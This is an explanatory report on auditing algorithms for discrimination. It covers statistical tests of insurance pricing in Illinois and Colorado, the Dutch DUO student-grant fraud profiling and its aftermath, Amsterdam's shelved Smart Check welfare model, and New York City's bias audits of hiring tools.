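All 34 insurers failed, with premiums 9% to 43% higher in minority zip codes than in white ones of similar risk. The researchers convert this to $34 to $158 a year by applying each insurer's percentage to the average premium across all 34, about $370. A cheap insurer's customers would therefore see a smaller difference in dollars. Some of the insurers are sister companies with identical results, so the data contain fewer than 34 independent pricing systems.

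The verdict depends heavily on the 5% tolerance. Under the four-fifths range alone, the published intervals would give 17 passes, 9 fails and 8 cases of insufficient information. An insurer could then pass while charging minority areas 20% more for similar risk. A range designed for hiring rates seems much too generous for prices, though the paper contains no independent argument for 5% either. The paper's suggestion for future work is to tie the tolerance to what the gap costs consumers.

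### What the proxy test detected

The researchers also ran the coefficient-shift test on each insurer's premiums, to see how much the coefficient on risk changed when they added the minority marker. Testers usually treat the two coefficients as independent estimates and add their variances. But both regressions use the same prices, so the estimates rise and fall together. The variance of the shift is:

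Var(φ̂ − φ̂′) = Var(φ̂) + Var(φ̂′) − 2 Cov(φ̂, φ̂′)

Leaving out the last term makes the shift look much less certain than it is. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the coefficient shifted by 12.5%. With the usual standard error of 0.0245, that shift is 1.34 standard errors from zero, below the cut-off of 1.645. With the corrected standard error of 0.0021, it is 15.7 standard errors from zero. Across all the insurers, the correction reduced the standard error by 92% on average.

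The researchers flagged an insurer if its shift was statistically significant and larger than 10%, a threshold they chose themselves. The usual formula flagged none of the 34 insurers. With the corrected formula, all 34 shifts were significant and 16 exceeded 10%.

The correction matters, but the flags are harder to interpret than the price gaps. In the North and South example, the test worked because it used claims. If the tester ran it on the group-blind premiums instead, it would find nothing, because region alone explains the difference between $380 and $220 and adding the group leaves the coefficient at 160. When the test uses premiums, the coefficient shifts only if the regression fails to reproduce the insurer's formula and the missing part is related to group. The Illinois flags are therefore better evidence that something missing from the regression raises prices in minority areas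 than that insurers use risk as a stand-in for race.

The two tests also overlap, because in a regression of this kind the shift equals the minority price gap multiplied by a number that reflects how closely minority status follows risk. That number is the same for every insurer, since they all quoted for the same zip codes. In the published results, each shift is about 9% of the insurer's gap. Dividing the shift by the coefficient on risk, to get a percentage, produces some odd rankings. USAA Casualty was flagged with a gap of only $35 because its prices barely respond to the state's risk figure, while Metropolitan Group had a gap of $120 and wasn't flagged.

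### The dispute over risk

The findings depend on whether the state's risk figure is a fair basis for comparison. James Lynch, then chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, objected in *Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017) that the original investigation compared the claims of all drivers in a zip code with the premium for one driver.

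In Lynch's example, people who drive a lot cost an insurer $200 a year in claims, and people who drive a little cost $100. Everyone in one zip code drives a lot, and everyone in a mostly minority zip code drives a little. A fair insurer would quote $200 to a heavy driver in either place. But average claims in the minority zip code are $100, so a $200 quote there looks twice as high as it should be.

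ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied that they had compared zip codes with similar accident costs and found consistent results for more than 40 driver profiles. Insurance Journal printed the full reply in *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite 'Errors' in Industry Criticism* (2017). Neither point resolves the objection, because in Lynch's example every kind of driver would seem overcharged in the minority zip code. Huang and Hooker's regression has the same weakness because it controls for the same average.

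However, the objection leaves open whether the measured gap is too large or too small. It would be too large if drivers in minority areas more often had low mileage, or other traits that lower an individual's premium, than drivers in white areas with the same average claims. It would be too small if they more often had poor credit or past accidents, because a schoolteacher with excellent credit would then be a better risk than the local average suggests. Settling this requires each insurer's own claims by zip code. ProPublica and Consumer Reports noted that the industry does not release them, and that internal data from one insurer, Nationwide, had shown a greater disparity than the statewide figures.

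Huang and Hooker present the audit as an illustration of their method, not a definitive verdict on any insurer. The risk figures are from 2012 to 2014 and the quotes from 2017. The researchers could control for only two factors, and on average the regressions explained 44% of the variation in prices. Neighbourhood data can't show whether an insurer treats two people on the same street differently. The results give a regulator good reason to demand better data, but they don't prove unlawful pricing.

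### Colorado's draft test

Colorado's 2021 insurance law could already give a regulator such data. The law, which is separate from the state's general AI law, requires insurers to test whether their use of external consumer data leads to unfair discrimination. According to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *SB21-169 and Life Insurance* (2023), external consumer data include credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership, education and court records. The law covers life, car, home and health insurance, and protects characteristics including race, religion, sex and disability. It doesn't require insurers to collect data on these characteristics.

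The Division started with life insurance and released a draft test in September 2023. It covered only race and ethnicity. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* sets out the steps:

1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from first name, surname and address, as Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander or white.
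2. Run one regression on approvals and another on the premium per $1,000 of cover, comparing each minority group with white applicants. The insurer may control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. Stop if no difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.
4. For a significant difference, stop if it is below 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% of the average premium.
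5. Otherwise, run a regression with all the underwriting variables and then repeat it with race and ethnicity added. If the coefficient on any external data variable changes, the insurer must treat that variable, and any model using it, as unfairly discriminatory.
6. Fix the problem immediately, test the fix and report the results to the Division every year.

Steps 2 to 4 test for conditional demographic parity with a short list of permitted controls, and step 5 is a coefficient-shift test. The 5% tolerance is sensible in principle because it saves large insurers from having to investigate trivial gaps. But step 3 lets a small insurer stop if it has too little data to show a statistically significant difference, however large the gap. Equivalence testing would instead return "insufficient information" in that case.

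Step 5 is the weakest part of the draft because it applies the shift test to premiums and approvals instead of claims. In the North and South example, the average premium for group B is 16% above the overall average, so the insurer would reach step 5. Adding group to the regression would then leave the coefficient on region unchanged, so region would pass the test even though it caused the large gap in premiums.

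Insurers usually calculate real premiums by multiplying several factors together, so a simple regression won't reproduce them exactly, which creates the opposite problem. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) commented that adding variables to a regression often changes the coefficients already there. The draft set no minimum size for that change, so even a tiny one would have been enough for an external variable to fail the test. The Academy offered to help the Division choose a threshold.

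The Academy supported testing in general but also warned that small insurers may have too few applicants from some groups. It added that different versions of the race estimate, such as those using 2010 or 2020 census data, could lead to different conclusions. It also asked why the permitted controls left out health history, a traditional underwriting factor. This omission is less serious than it sounds because a gap at that stage only triggers further testing, and the regressions in step 5 include health.

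Relying on estimated race may be more damaging. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that regression tests like these are distorted in the same ways as lenders' disparity measures, even if the estimate is right for most people. An insurer with a true gap of 6% could easily measure 4% and stop at step 4.

### Three years of waivers

The Division never adopted the draft. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, presented its own version in June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). A separate rule on governance had taken effect in November 2023. It requires insurers to keep an inventory of their models, monitor them, make senior managers accountable for them, and report each year on their testing for unfair discrimination.

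Insurers asked how they could describe tests that the Division had not yet specified. In October 2024 the Division waived the description for the report due that December. A year later it extended the waiver to the 2025 report, and the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) stated that the Division expected later reports to include the description. In June 2026 the Division dropped that deadline too. The waiver now covers life, car and health insurers until the Division adopts testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

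The rest of the governance rule still applies, so Colorado's insurers must document who is responsible for their models but don't have to report whether those models lead to higher prices for some groups. Five years after the law passed, the state had no official method for the law's central test.

### New York's guidance

New York has taken a less prescriptive route.

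## Dutch fraud checks on student grants and welfare

Lenders and insurers usually have to estimate people's race before they can test for disparities. Auditors examining how the Dutch government selected students for fraud checks had better data, because Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, has records of where the students and their parents were born. It could therefore count how many students of each background the government had selected. The government had been running the checks for more than a decade before that audit. Amsterdam's welfare department tested its own model for bias before relying on it, but still abandoned it after a three-month pilot.

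### How three facts became a risk score

The Education Executive Agency, known as DUO, pays student grants. Students who had left their parents' home could claim a grant for living away, and some claimed it without having moved out. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a points formula to decide whom to check. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, set it out:

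risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The points depended on the student's age and how far from their parents they lived. They ranged from 120, for students aged 15 to 18 in the same postcode as their parents, to 5, for students aged 25 or over who lived more than 50 km away. The adjustment added as many as 30 points in some cases where DUO's record of a student's age differed from the municipality's. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

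The education factor alone could decide the outcome. The table shows the scores of students aged 21 or 22 who lived 2 to 5 km from their parents, which was worth 65 points.

| Type of education | Factor | Score | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational, levels 1–2 | 1.2 | 78 | High |
| Vocational, levels 3–4 | 1.1 | 72 | High |
| Higher professional | 1.0 | 65 | High |
| University | 0.8 | 52 | Medium |

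The formula does not refer to origin, but two of its three factors were closely correlated with it. In 2014, 22% of grant recipients had a non-European migration background, meaning they or at least one of their parents were born outside Europe. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) puts their share at 63.3% in the lowest two levels of vocational education and 13.2% at university. They made up more than 40% of the students who lived within a kilometre of their parents but in a different postcode, and 11.1% of those who lived more than 50 km away. The formula gave extra points for vocational education and for living close to parents, so these students received higher scores.

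Age partly offset the effect of the other two factors. The formula gave older students fewer points, and students with a non-European background made up 43.2% of recipients aged 25 or over.

DUO looked for discrimination in 2019, after a national scandal over false fraud accusations against parents who claimed childcare benefits. It checked only for direct discrimination and found none, according to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). In 2023, journalists asked lawyers about the students they were defending against DUO's accusations. Of 376 students, 367 had a migration background. That figure was alarming but hard to interpret, since students who hire lawyers may differ from other accused students.

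### Counting with the statistics office

DUO held no data on migration background, and EU data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit foundation, which had to produce its first report without such data. For the second report, DUO sent its records to Statistics Netherlands, which combined them with data on country of birth and returned only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten. Statistics Netherlands withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Algorithm Audit requested totals for 1,401 groups, such as university students of a certain age. Neither Algorithm Audit nor DUO learned any individual student's background.

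The totals cover everyone who received the grant on 1 February 2014, so Algorithm Audit could measure the gaps directly instead of estimating them from a sample. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Algorithm Audit's published counts and ratios.

| Stage in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background | Rate among students with a non-European background | Rate among students of Dutch origin |
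|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | | |
| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% | 28% | 14% |
| Visited at home | 2,810 | 63.2% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to score as high risk, and 6.2 times as likely to get a home visit. The four-fifths rule of thumb would have missed the disparity in home visits if the tester had counted avoiding a visit as the favourable outcome. About 96.8% of students with a non-European background and 99.5% of students of Dutch origin avoided one, a ratio of 0.97, which is well above the rule's 0.8 threshold.

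Most of the disparity arose after the algorithm had scored the students, when DUO's staff chose whom to visit. Among students the algorithm had rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be picked as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It pointed to the written instructions, which exempted student houses from visits, while registration at a relative's address was one of the grounds for a visit.

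The instructions also required staff to count distance a second time. In 2014, students living in the same postcode as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but their chance of a visit was 8.3 times the average. Algorithm Audit advised DUO not to use the same criterion at more than one step.

The 2019 figures are the best argument for testing the whole process. That year, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to score as high risk. Many of them, including refugees, had parents whose address DUO didn't know, so the formula put them in an "unknown" category. Students with a non-European background were still 3.6 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to be selected for a visit. An auditor who tested only the algorithm's output would have concluded that it slightly favoured them.

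The accountancy firm PwC had studied the checks using weaker data, migration figures for postcode areas, and could not say with certainty whether DUO had treated similar cases the same way. The statistics office's data also settled that question. The education ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament, acknowledged that the new figures suggested a stronger distortion than PwC's had.

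### Whether the checks found real misuse

DUO's strongest defence is that its process worked. In 2014, it found misuse by 38.9% of the students it selected, compared with 3.6% of a random sample. The counts in the table imply that DUO also found misuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background, compared with 16% of visits to everyone else.

Algorithm Audit attributes the high share of students with a non-European background among those caught largely to excessive checking. That explains part of it, but these students received 63% of the visits and made up 86% of those caught. The two shares would have been equal if visits had been equally likely to find misuse in every group. Misuse may have been more common among the students DUO selected from this group, or the staff may have had better leads about them. The visits themselves may also have been biased, which nobody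 was able to test.

Random samples could have resolved this, because they don't depend on the formula or on staff decisions, but DUO's were too small. The samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017 contained about 14 and 11 cases of misuse, far too few to compare groups.

Even a real difference in misuse would not have justified this formula. The random samples showed no consistent link between misuse and either education or age, and they supported using distance only for certain distance bands. The 38.9% hit rate doesn't justify the formula either, because it reflects the staff's choices as well as the score. Students with a non-European background were still three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a visit that found no misuse.

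DUO switched to random checks in 2023, which removes the disparity in selection but requires far more visits to find the same number of cases. At a hit rate of about 3.7%, DUO would need some 33,500 visits to find 1,240 cases, the number it found with 2,810 visits. More than 32,000 of the random visits would be to students who had done nothing wrong, though these would be spread proportionately across groups.

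### Looking for disadvantaged groups without data on origin

Few organisations can ask a statistics office for help. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, used DUO's records to test a method that needs no data on protected attributes. It is called unsupervised bias detection because nobody tells the program which groups to compare. The program works as follows:

1. Put all students in one cluster, and mark each as high risk or not.
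2. Choose the cluster in which this outcome varies most.
3. Split that cluster in two, so that students with similar education, age and distance from their parents end up together.
4. Keep the split if both parts are above a minimum size, then return to step 2 until no cluster can be divided further.
5. Using the fifth of the students held back from the earlier steps, test whether the high-risk rate in each cluster differs from the rate outside it.

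The held-back data matter because the program searches for unusual clusters. Testing those clusters on the same students used to find them would produce too many differences that were due to chance. Holstege and colleagues also used a stricter significance threshold because they tested several clusters.

They left out 34,050 students whose risk was unknown, and the program sorted the rest into three clusters:

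| | Students | Scored as high risk | Non-European background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students living far from their parents |
| Cluster 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| Cluster 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students living closer to their parents |

The program's input did not include figures on migration background. The researchers added them afterwards from the statistics office's totals to check whether the most heavily flagged cluster matched the group that the earlier audit had found to be disadvantaged. It did, and data from 2019 gave a similar result.

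This was an easy test, though, because the program sorted students by the same three factors that DUO's formula used, so the clusters were almost bound to have different scores. Anyone who read DUO's points table could have seen that vocational students living near their parents scored highest. Neither the table nor the clusters showed that many of these students had a non-European background. That information came from the statistics office. Without it, DUO would have needed someone to look at cluster 3 and recognise that many of its students had such a background.

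The method is also sensitive to its settings. In an earlier run, Algorithm Audit set the minimum cluster size at 25,000, and the most heavily flagged cluster contained only students from levels 3 and 4 of vocational education, leaving out levels 1 and 2, where the share of students with a non-European background was highest. A tester should run the program with several settings and treat a cluster as a lead, as Holstege and colleagues recommend. The method is likely to be more useful for a model with dozens of inputs, where nobody can see the pattern by reading a table.

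### The ruling, the apology and the bill

In March 2024 the education minister concluded that the checks had involved indirect discrimination, and apologised. The education ministry admitted that the process had lacked a sound basis from the start and that neither the ministry nor DUO had maintained it properly. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) goes further and describes the profiling as discrimination by race and socio-economic status.

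The Dutch data protection authority published its own findings on 11 November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Computable reported that the authority found the algorithm discriminatory because DUO had no objective justification for the criteria, which made its use of personal data unlawful. According to Privacy-Web's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak*, the authority observed that people often think of discrimination only in terms of characteristics such as origin or religion, and that DUO had at first overlooked the effect of the other data it recorded.

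On 29 October 2024 the Overijssel district court excluded the evidence in one student's case and annulled the decision against the student. It ruled that DUO had obtained the evidence unlawfully because the selection was discriminatory. The ministry expected other courts to agree, and decided to cancel every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. This affected about 10,000 students and would cost €47 million, plus €14 million to carry out.

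In the education ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), the minister accepted that the state was liable and announced compensation for other harm. The ministry will offer €2,000 plus interest to students who had a visit and a financial penalty, and they can ask for an individual assessment instead. It will offer €500 to about 12,000 people who had a visit but no penalty. They cannot ask for an individual assessment, because the ministry assumes they suffered no further loss. The ministry expects the scheme to run until 2030 and cost €80 million, about half of it for administration.

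Some of this money will go to students who did misuse the grant. The ministry accepts this because it can no longer prove who they were without the unlawful evidence. Better testing in 2012 would have protected the students DUO wrongly suspected and preserved its ability to punish misuse.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam wanted to avoid this kind of failure. When someone applies for welfare there, a staff member screens the application and passes it to an investigator if it looks doubtful. The city built a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening.

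Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is based on a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city handed over its code and documents as soon as the reporters asked. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city was confident at the time that it had designed a fair system. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them totals by group. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but they saw no sign of manipulation.

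The city had a reasonable case for trying a model. It wanted to investigate fewer people while rejecting a larger share of those it investigated. According to the account published by the Pulitzer Center, officials believed they could prevent fraud and protect citizens' rights at the same time. The existing process was also biased. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and seemed more likely to wrongly investigate people with only Dutch nationality than people with another one. A model could in principle do better, and the city could test it on thousands of applications, which is difficult to do with a caseworker's judgement.

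Smart Check used 15 inputs. The developers left out gender, racial background and other characteristics protected by law, but knew the remaining inputs could still act as proxies for these. They chose a type of model that lets people see how each input contributes to the score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The prediction target was a weaker part of the design. The model learned to predict whether staff had found a past case "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to interpretation. This label was a proxy for whether an application was incorrect, and the model could reproduce any bias in the staff's decisions. The training data also consisted of past investigations, so more than half of the cases had this label, whereas the caseworkers' process flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients.

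### Choosing which errors to equalise

The verdict on the first model depended on the measure of fairness:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not have been flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

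The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but Dutch applicants by the last, because its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong.

Amsterdam chose the second measure, which it called the false positive share. Investigating people without cause harms them, and the city wanted each group to bear an equal share of that harm. It rejected the last measure as too focused on how efficiently the model picked cases.

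The choice was defensible, but wrongly flagging the same share of each group does not give honest applicants in each group the same risk of being flagged. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants gave no reason for investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, those applicants would have had a 28% chance of being flagged if Dutch and a 37% chance if not.

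The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

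### Reweighting the training data

The developers tried to correct this by reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the training data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and staff labelled 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western cases as worth investigating. Reweighting counts each of those 40 Western cases as 1.25 cases and each of those 60 non-Western cases as 0.83. It reverses these weights for the remaining cases. After weighting, each group has 50 cases labelled as worth investigating in every 100, so an input that only reveals nationality no longer helps to predict the label.

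In the city's tests, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But, as expected from the arithmetic of error rates, it widened the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong, the measure the city had rejected. The first model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting, which corrected only for nationality, made that difference larger.

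### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every new welfare application, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

It also failed at its main task. The city had wanted fewer investigations and more rejections, but the number of investigations rose, and they were barely more likely than before to find a problem. The training data is probably part of the reason, because a model trained on cases where more than half deserve investigation will overestimate how common such cases are among ordinary applicants. A threshold higher than 0.56 would have reduced the number of flags.

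The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting balances the labels in old cases, but errors may still be unbalanced among new applicants, who may differ from the old ones. Developers should therefore test a corrected model on new cases before it affects anyone. Amsterdam did this with its first model, but it put the corrected one into live use after the model looked fair on existing data.

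Amsterdam announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the pilot. The city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the tool as out of use. It also lists three assessments, including one on data protection and one on human rights, so the pilot did not fail for lack of formal assessments.

Given the evidence, the city was right to stop the pilot, because the model had led to more investigations without a clear gain. But stopping meant going back to caseworkers, who had biases of their own. The model had replaced their screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same pool of applications. If caseworkers had screened a random half, the city would have learned whether the model was worse than their screening or had only fallen short of expectations.

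### What equal error rates leave out

The council that represents benefit recipients objected to Smart Check, and balancing errors between groups did not address its objection. The city's chosen measure compares groups with each other, so it cannot show whether the total harm is acceptable. If a model wrongly flags 5% of every group and a new version wrongly flags 15% of every group, both are perfectly fair by that measure, even though the new version wrongly flags three times as many applicants.

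The measure also counts every wrongful investigation as one error, whatever happens to the person. In Amsterdam, an investigator may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. Earlier reporting by Lighthouse Reports and others has shown that such investigations can be stressful or even traumatising. Applicants who are waiting for money to live on cannot easily refuse. A city could reduce the harm of each mistake by asking for a missing document before visiting the applicant's home, but error rates would not reflect this improvement.

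An error rate also cannot settle whether the city should screen poor people for suspicion at all. Better statistics would not satisfy someone who objects to the screening itself, so the city would have to defend the policy. The city can only learn what people object to by asking them, preferably before it chooses a measure and builds a model around it.

In 2024, DUO staff and the education ministry held eleven meetings with a total of 83 students who had been through the checks. The students said they understood why DUO had to check, but objected to how it had done so. Some had felt defenceless, and for many the check had been one of their first contacts with the government. The ministry concluded that its guidelines for home visits had paid too little attention to students' lives, and DUO began to rewrite them. With only 83 participants, the meetings could not measure how common these experiences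 were, but they revealed a harm that would have remained even if DUO had visited every group at the same rate.

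## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a rule that employers may not use certain automated hiring tools until an independent auditor has compared how the tools treat people of different sexes and races. Employers must also publish the results. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, no other jurisdiction had required such audits of commercial systems. Amsterdam tested its welfare model by choice, and DUO's checks got a thorough audit only after journalists had raised the alarm.

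### Which tools need an audit

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means.

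Whether a tool needs an audit therefore depends on how the employer uses it as well as on the software. If two employers use the same scoring model, one that ranks applicants by the score alone needs an audit, while one that gives the score and an interview equal weight doesn't.

The employer must make sure the tool was audited within the past year. The vendor that built the tool has no such duty, although it may arrange one audit for all its customers. The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool.

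The employer must post on its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's size, selection or scoring rate, and impact ratio. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use a tool. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the rule doesn't require the employer to provide one. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation.

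### The impact ratio for selections and for scores

For a tool that selects people, the impact ratio is the adverse impact ratio, with the group that has the highest selection rate as the comparison. Auditors calculate it for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, such as Black men.

The combinations can reveal gaps that don't show up in the broader groups. In DCWP's worked example of 2,571 applicants, the ratio is 0.84 for Black applicants overall and 0.81 for Black men. The lowest ratio is 0.79, for Native American women; the tool selected 7 of the 17. The rule lets an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but the published summary must still give the group's size and selection rate.

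A tool that only scores people makes no selections to count. The auditor instead finds the median score of all applicants and works out what share of each group scored above it:

scoring rate = members of the group who scored above the overall median / all members of the group

impact ratio = the group's scoring rate / the highest group's scoring rate

In DCWP's example, a tool rates 168 applicants for "culture fit". It puts 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women above the median, so the women's rate is 0.82 of the men's.

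Using the median as the cut-off in every audit stops vendors from picking a flattering one. But few employers with many applicants interview half of them. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of A and 46% of B will score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. An employer that interviews the top 10% will invite 11.7% of A and 8.3% of B, a ratio of 0.70.

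### What the audit leaves out

The law doesn't set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers don't have to take any specific action after a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others. DCWP hasn't set a standard for statistical significance either.

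The council took its list of groups from a federal workforce report that covers sex, race and ethnicity, so auditors don't have to test for disadvantage by age or disability. They also don't have to examine the tool's inputs, so an audit might show that a tool selects fewer women without identifying which proxy variable is responsible.

The audit also doesn't test whether the tool can identify people who would do the job well. A tool that selected half of each group at random would get a perfect impact ratio of 1.00. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it settled a case against a trucking company that had turned women away because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many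 of the women had already done such work successfully. An audit like New York's could have revealed the gap between men and women, but not that the test was unjustified.

DCWP also forbids auditors to use imputed group membership. This avoids the errors that lenders' race estimates introduce, but it excludes everyone who declines to state their race. If too few records remain, the auditor can use test data instead. DCWP requires only that the published summary explain where the test data came from.

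### How pooling hides a gap

A vendor can pool records from many employers into one audit, and DCWP's guidance says the employers need not have used the tool for the same type of position. Pooling provides more data, but it can make a disparity disappear:

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role 1 | 400 of 500 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Role 2 | 100 of 500 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
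| Both roles | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 508 of 1,000 (50.8%) | 1.02 |

Group B's selection rate is less than four-fifths of group A's in each role, but slightly higher than A's overall because most of B's members applied for the role that is easier to get. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An auditor who followed the city's formula would treat B as the most selected group and report a ratio of 0.98 for A. If the tool had advanced B's applicants at A's rate for each role, it would have advanced 680 of them instead of 508.

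Pooling can also produce a disparity that doesn't exist within any single role. If those 680 advanced, the tool would treat the groups identically in both roles, but A's pooled ratio would still be 0.74.

Splitting the data by role leaves fewer people in each comparison. In role 2, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, so the gap would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. An auditor who tests hundreds of roles will also find some large gaps by chance. Auditors can solve these problems by reporting each role with its numbers and correcting for the number of tests, which is harder than publishing one average but well within their competence.

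### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, shows that pooling hid disparities in real hiring data. The study used records from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the vendor's database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

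The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The researchers tested each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact when a group's impact ratio was below four-fifths and the gap was statistically significant. They also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%.

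| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled ratio to the white rate | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Additional recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

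Both groups pass comfortably in the pooled data, as they did in earlier research by pymetrics staff. Grouping positions by broad occupation still hid nearly all the disparities. The exception was architecture and engineering, where the ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

The flagged positions received a disproportionate share of applications, partly because the significance test probably missed similar gaps in positions with fewer applicants. Without the correction for multiple tests, the number of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136.

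These disparities arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) recounts that in 2021 an outside team, working with the company's cooperation, concluded that pymetrics had passed its audit. A model can meet a fairness constraint on the data used to build it and still produce a gap among later applicants, much as Amsterdam's reweighted model did.

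The study has several limits. Its data end before New York began to enforce its law, so the pooled figures show only what such an audit would have found. About 60% of applicants didn't state their race. The applicants also came from many countries, with London the most common city, so for much of the data the American four-fifths standard is only a point of comparison. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they can't say whether any of the gaps had a business justification or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. They also don't know what recruiters did with the recommendations, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, so probably no one looked closely at the people the model had rejected.

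Impact ratios also can't measure how often the same person is rejected for every position they apply to. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, and different employers' models used them. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than expected if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. People rejected everywhere need not share any protected attribute, so discrimination law may not protect them.

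### Few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

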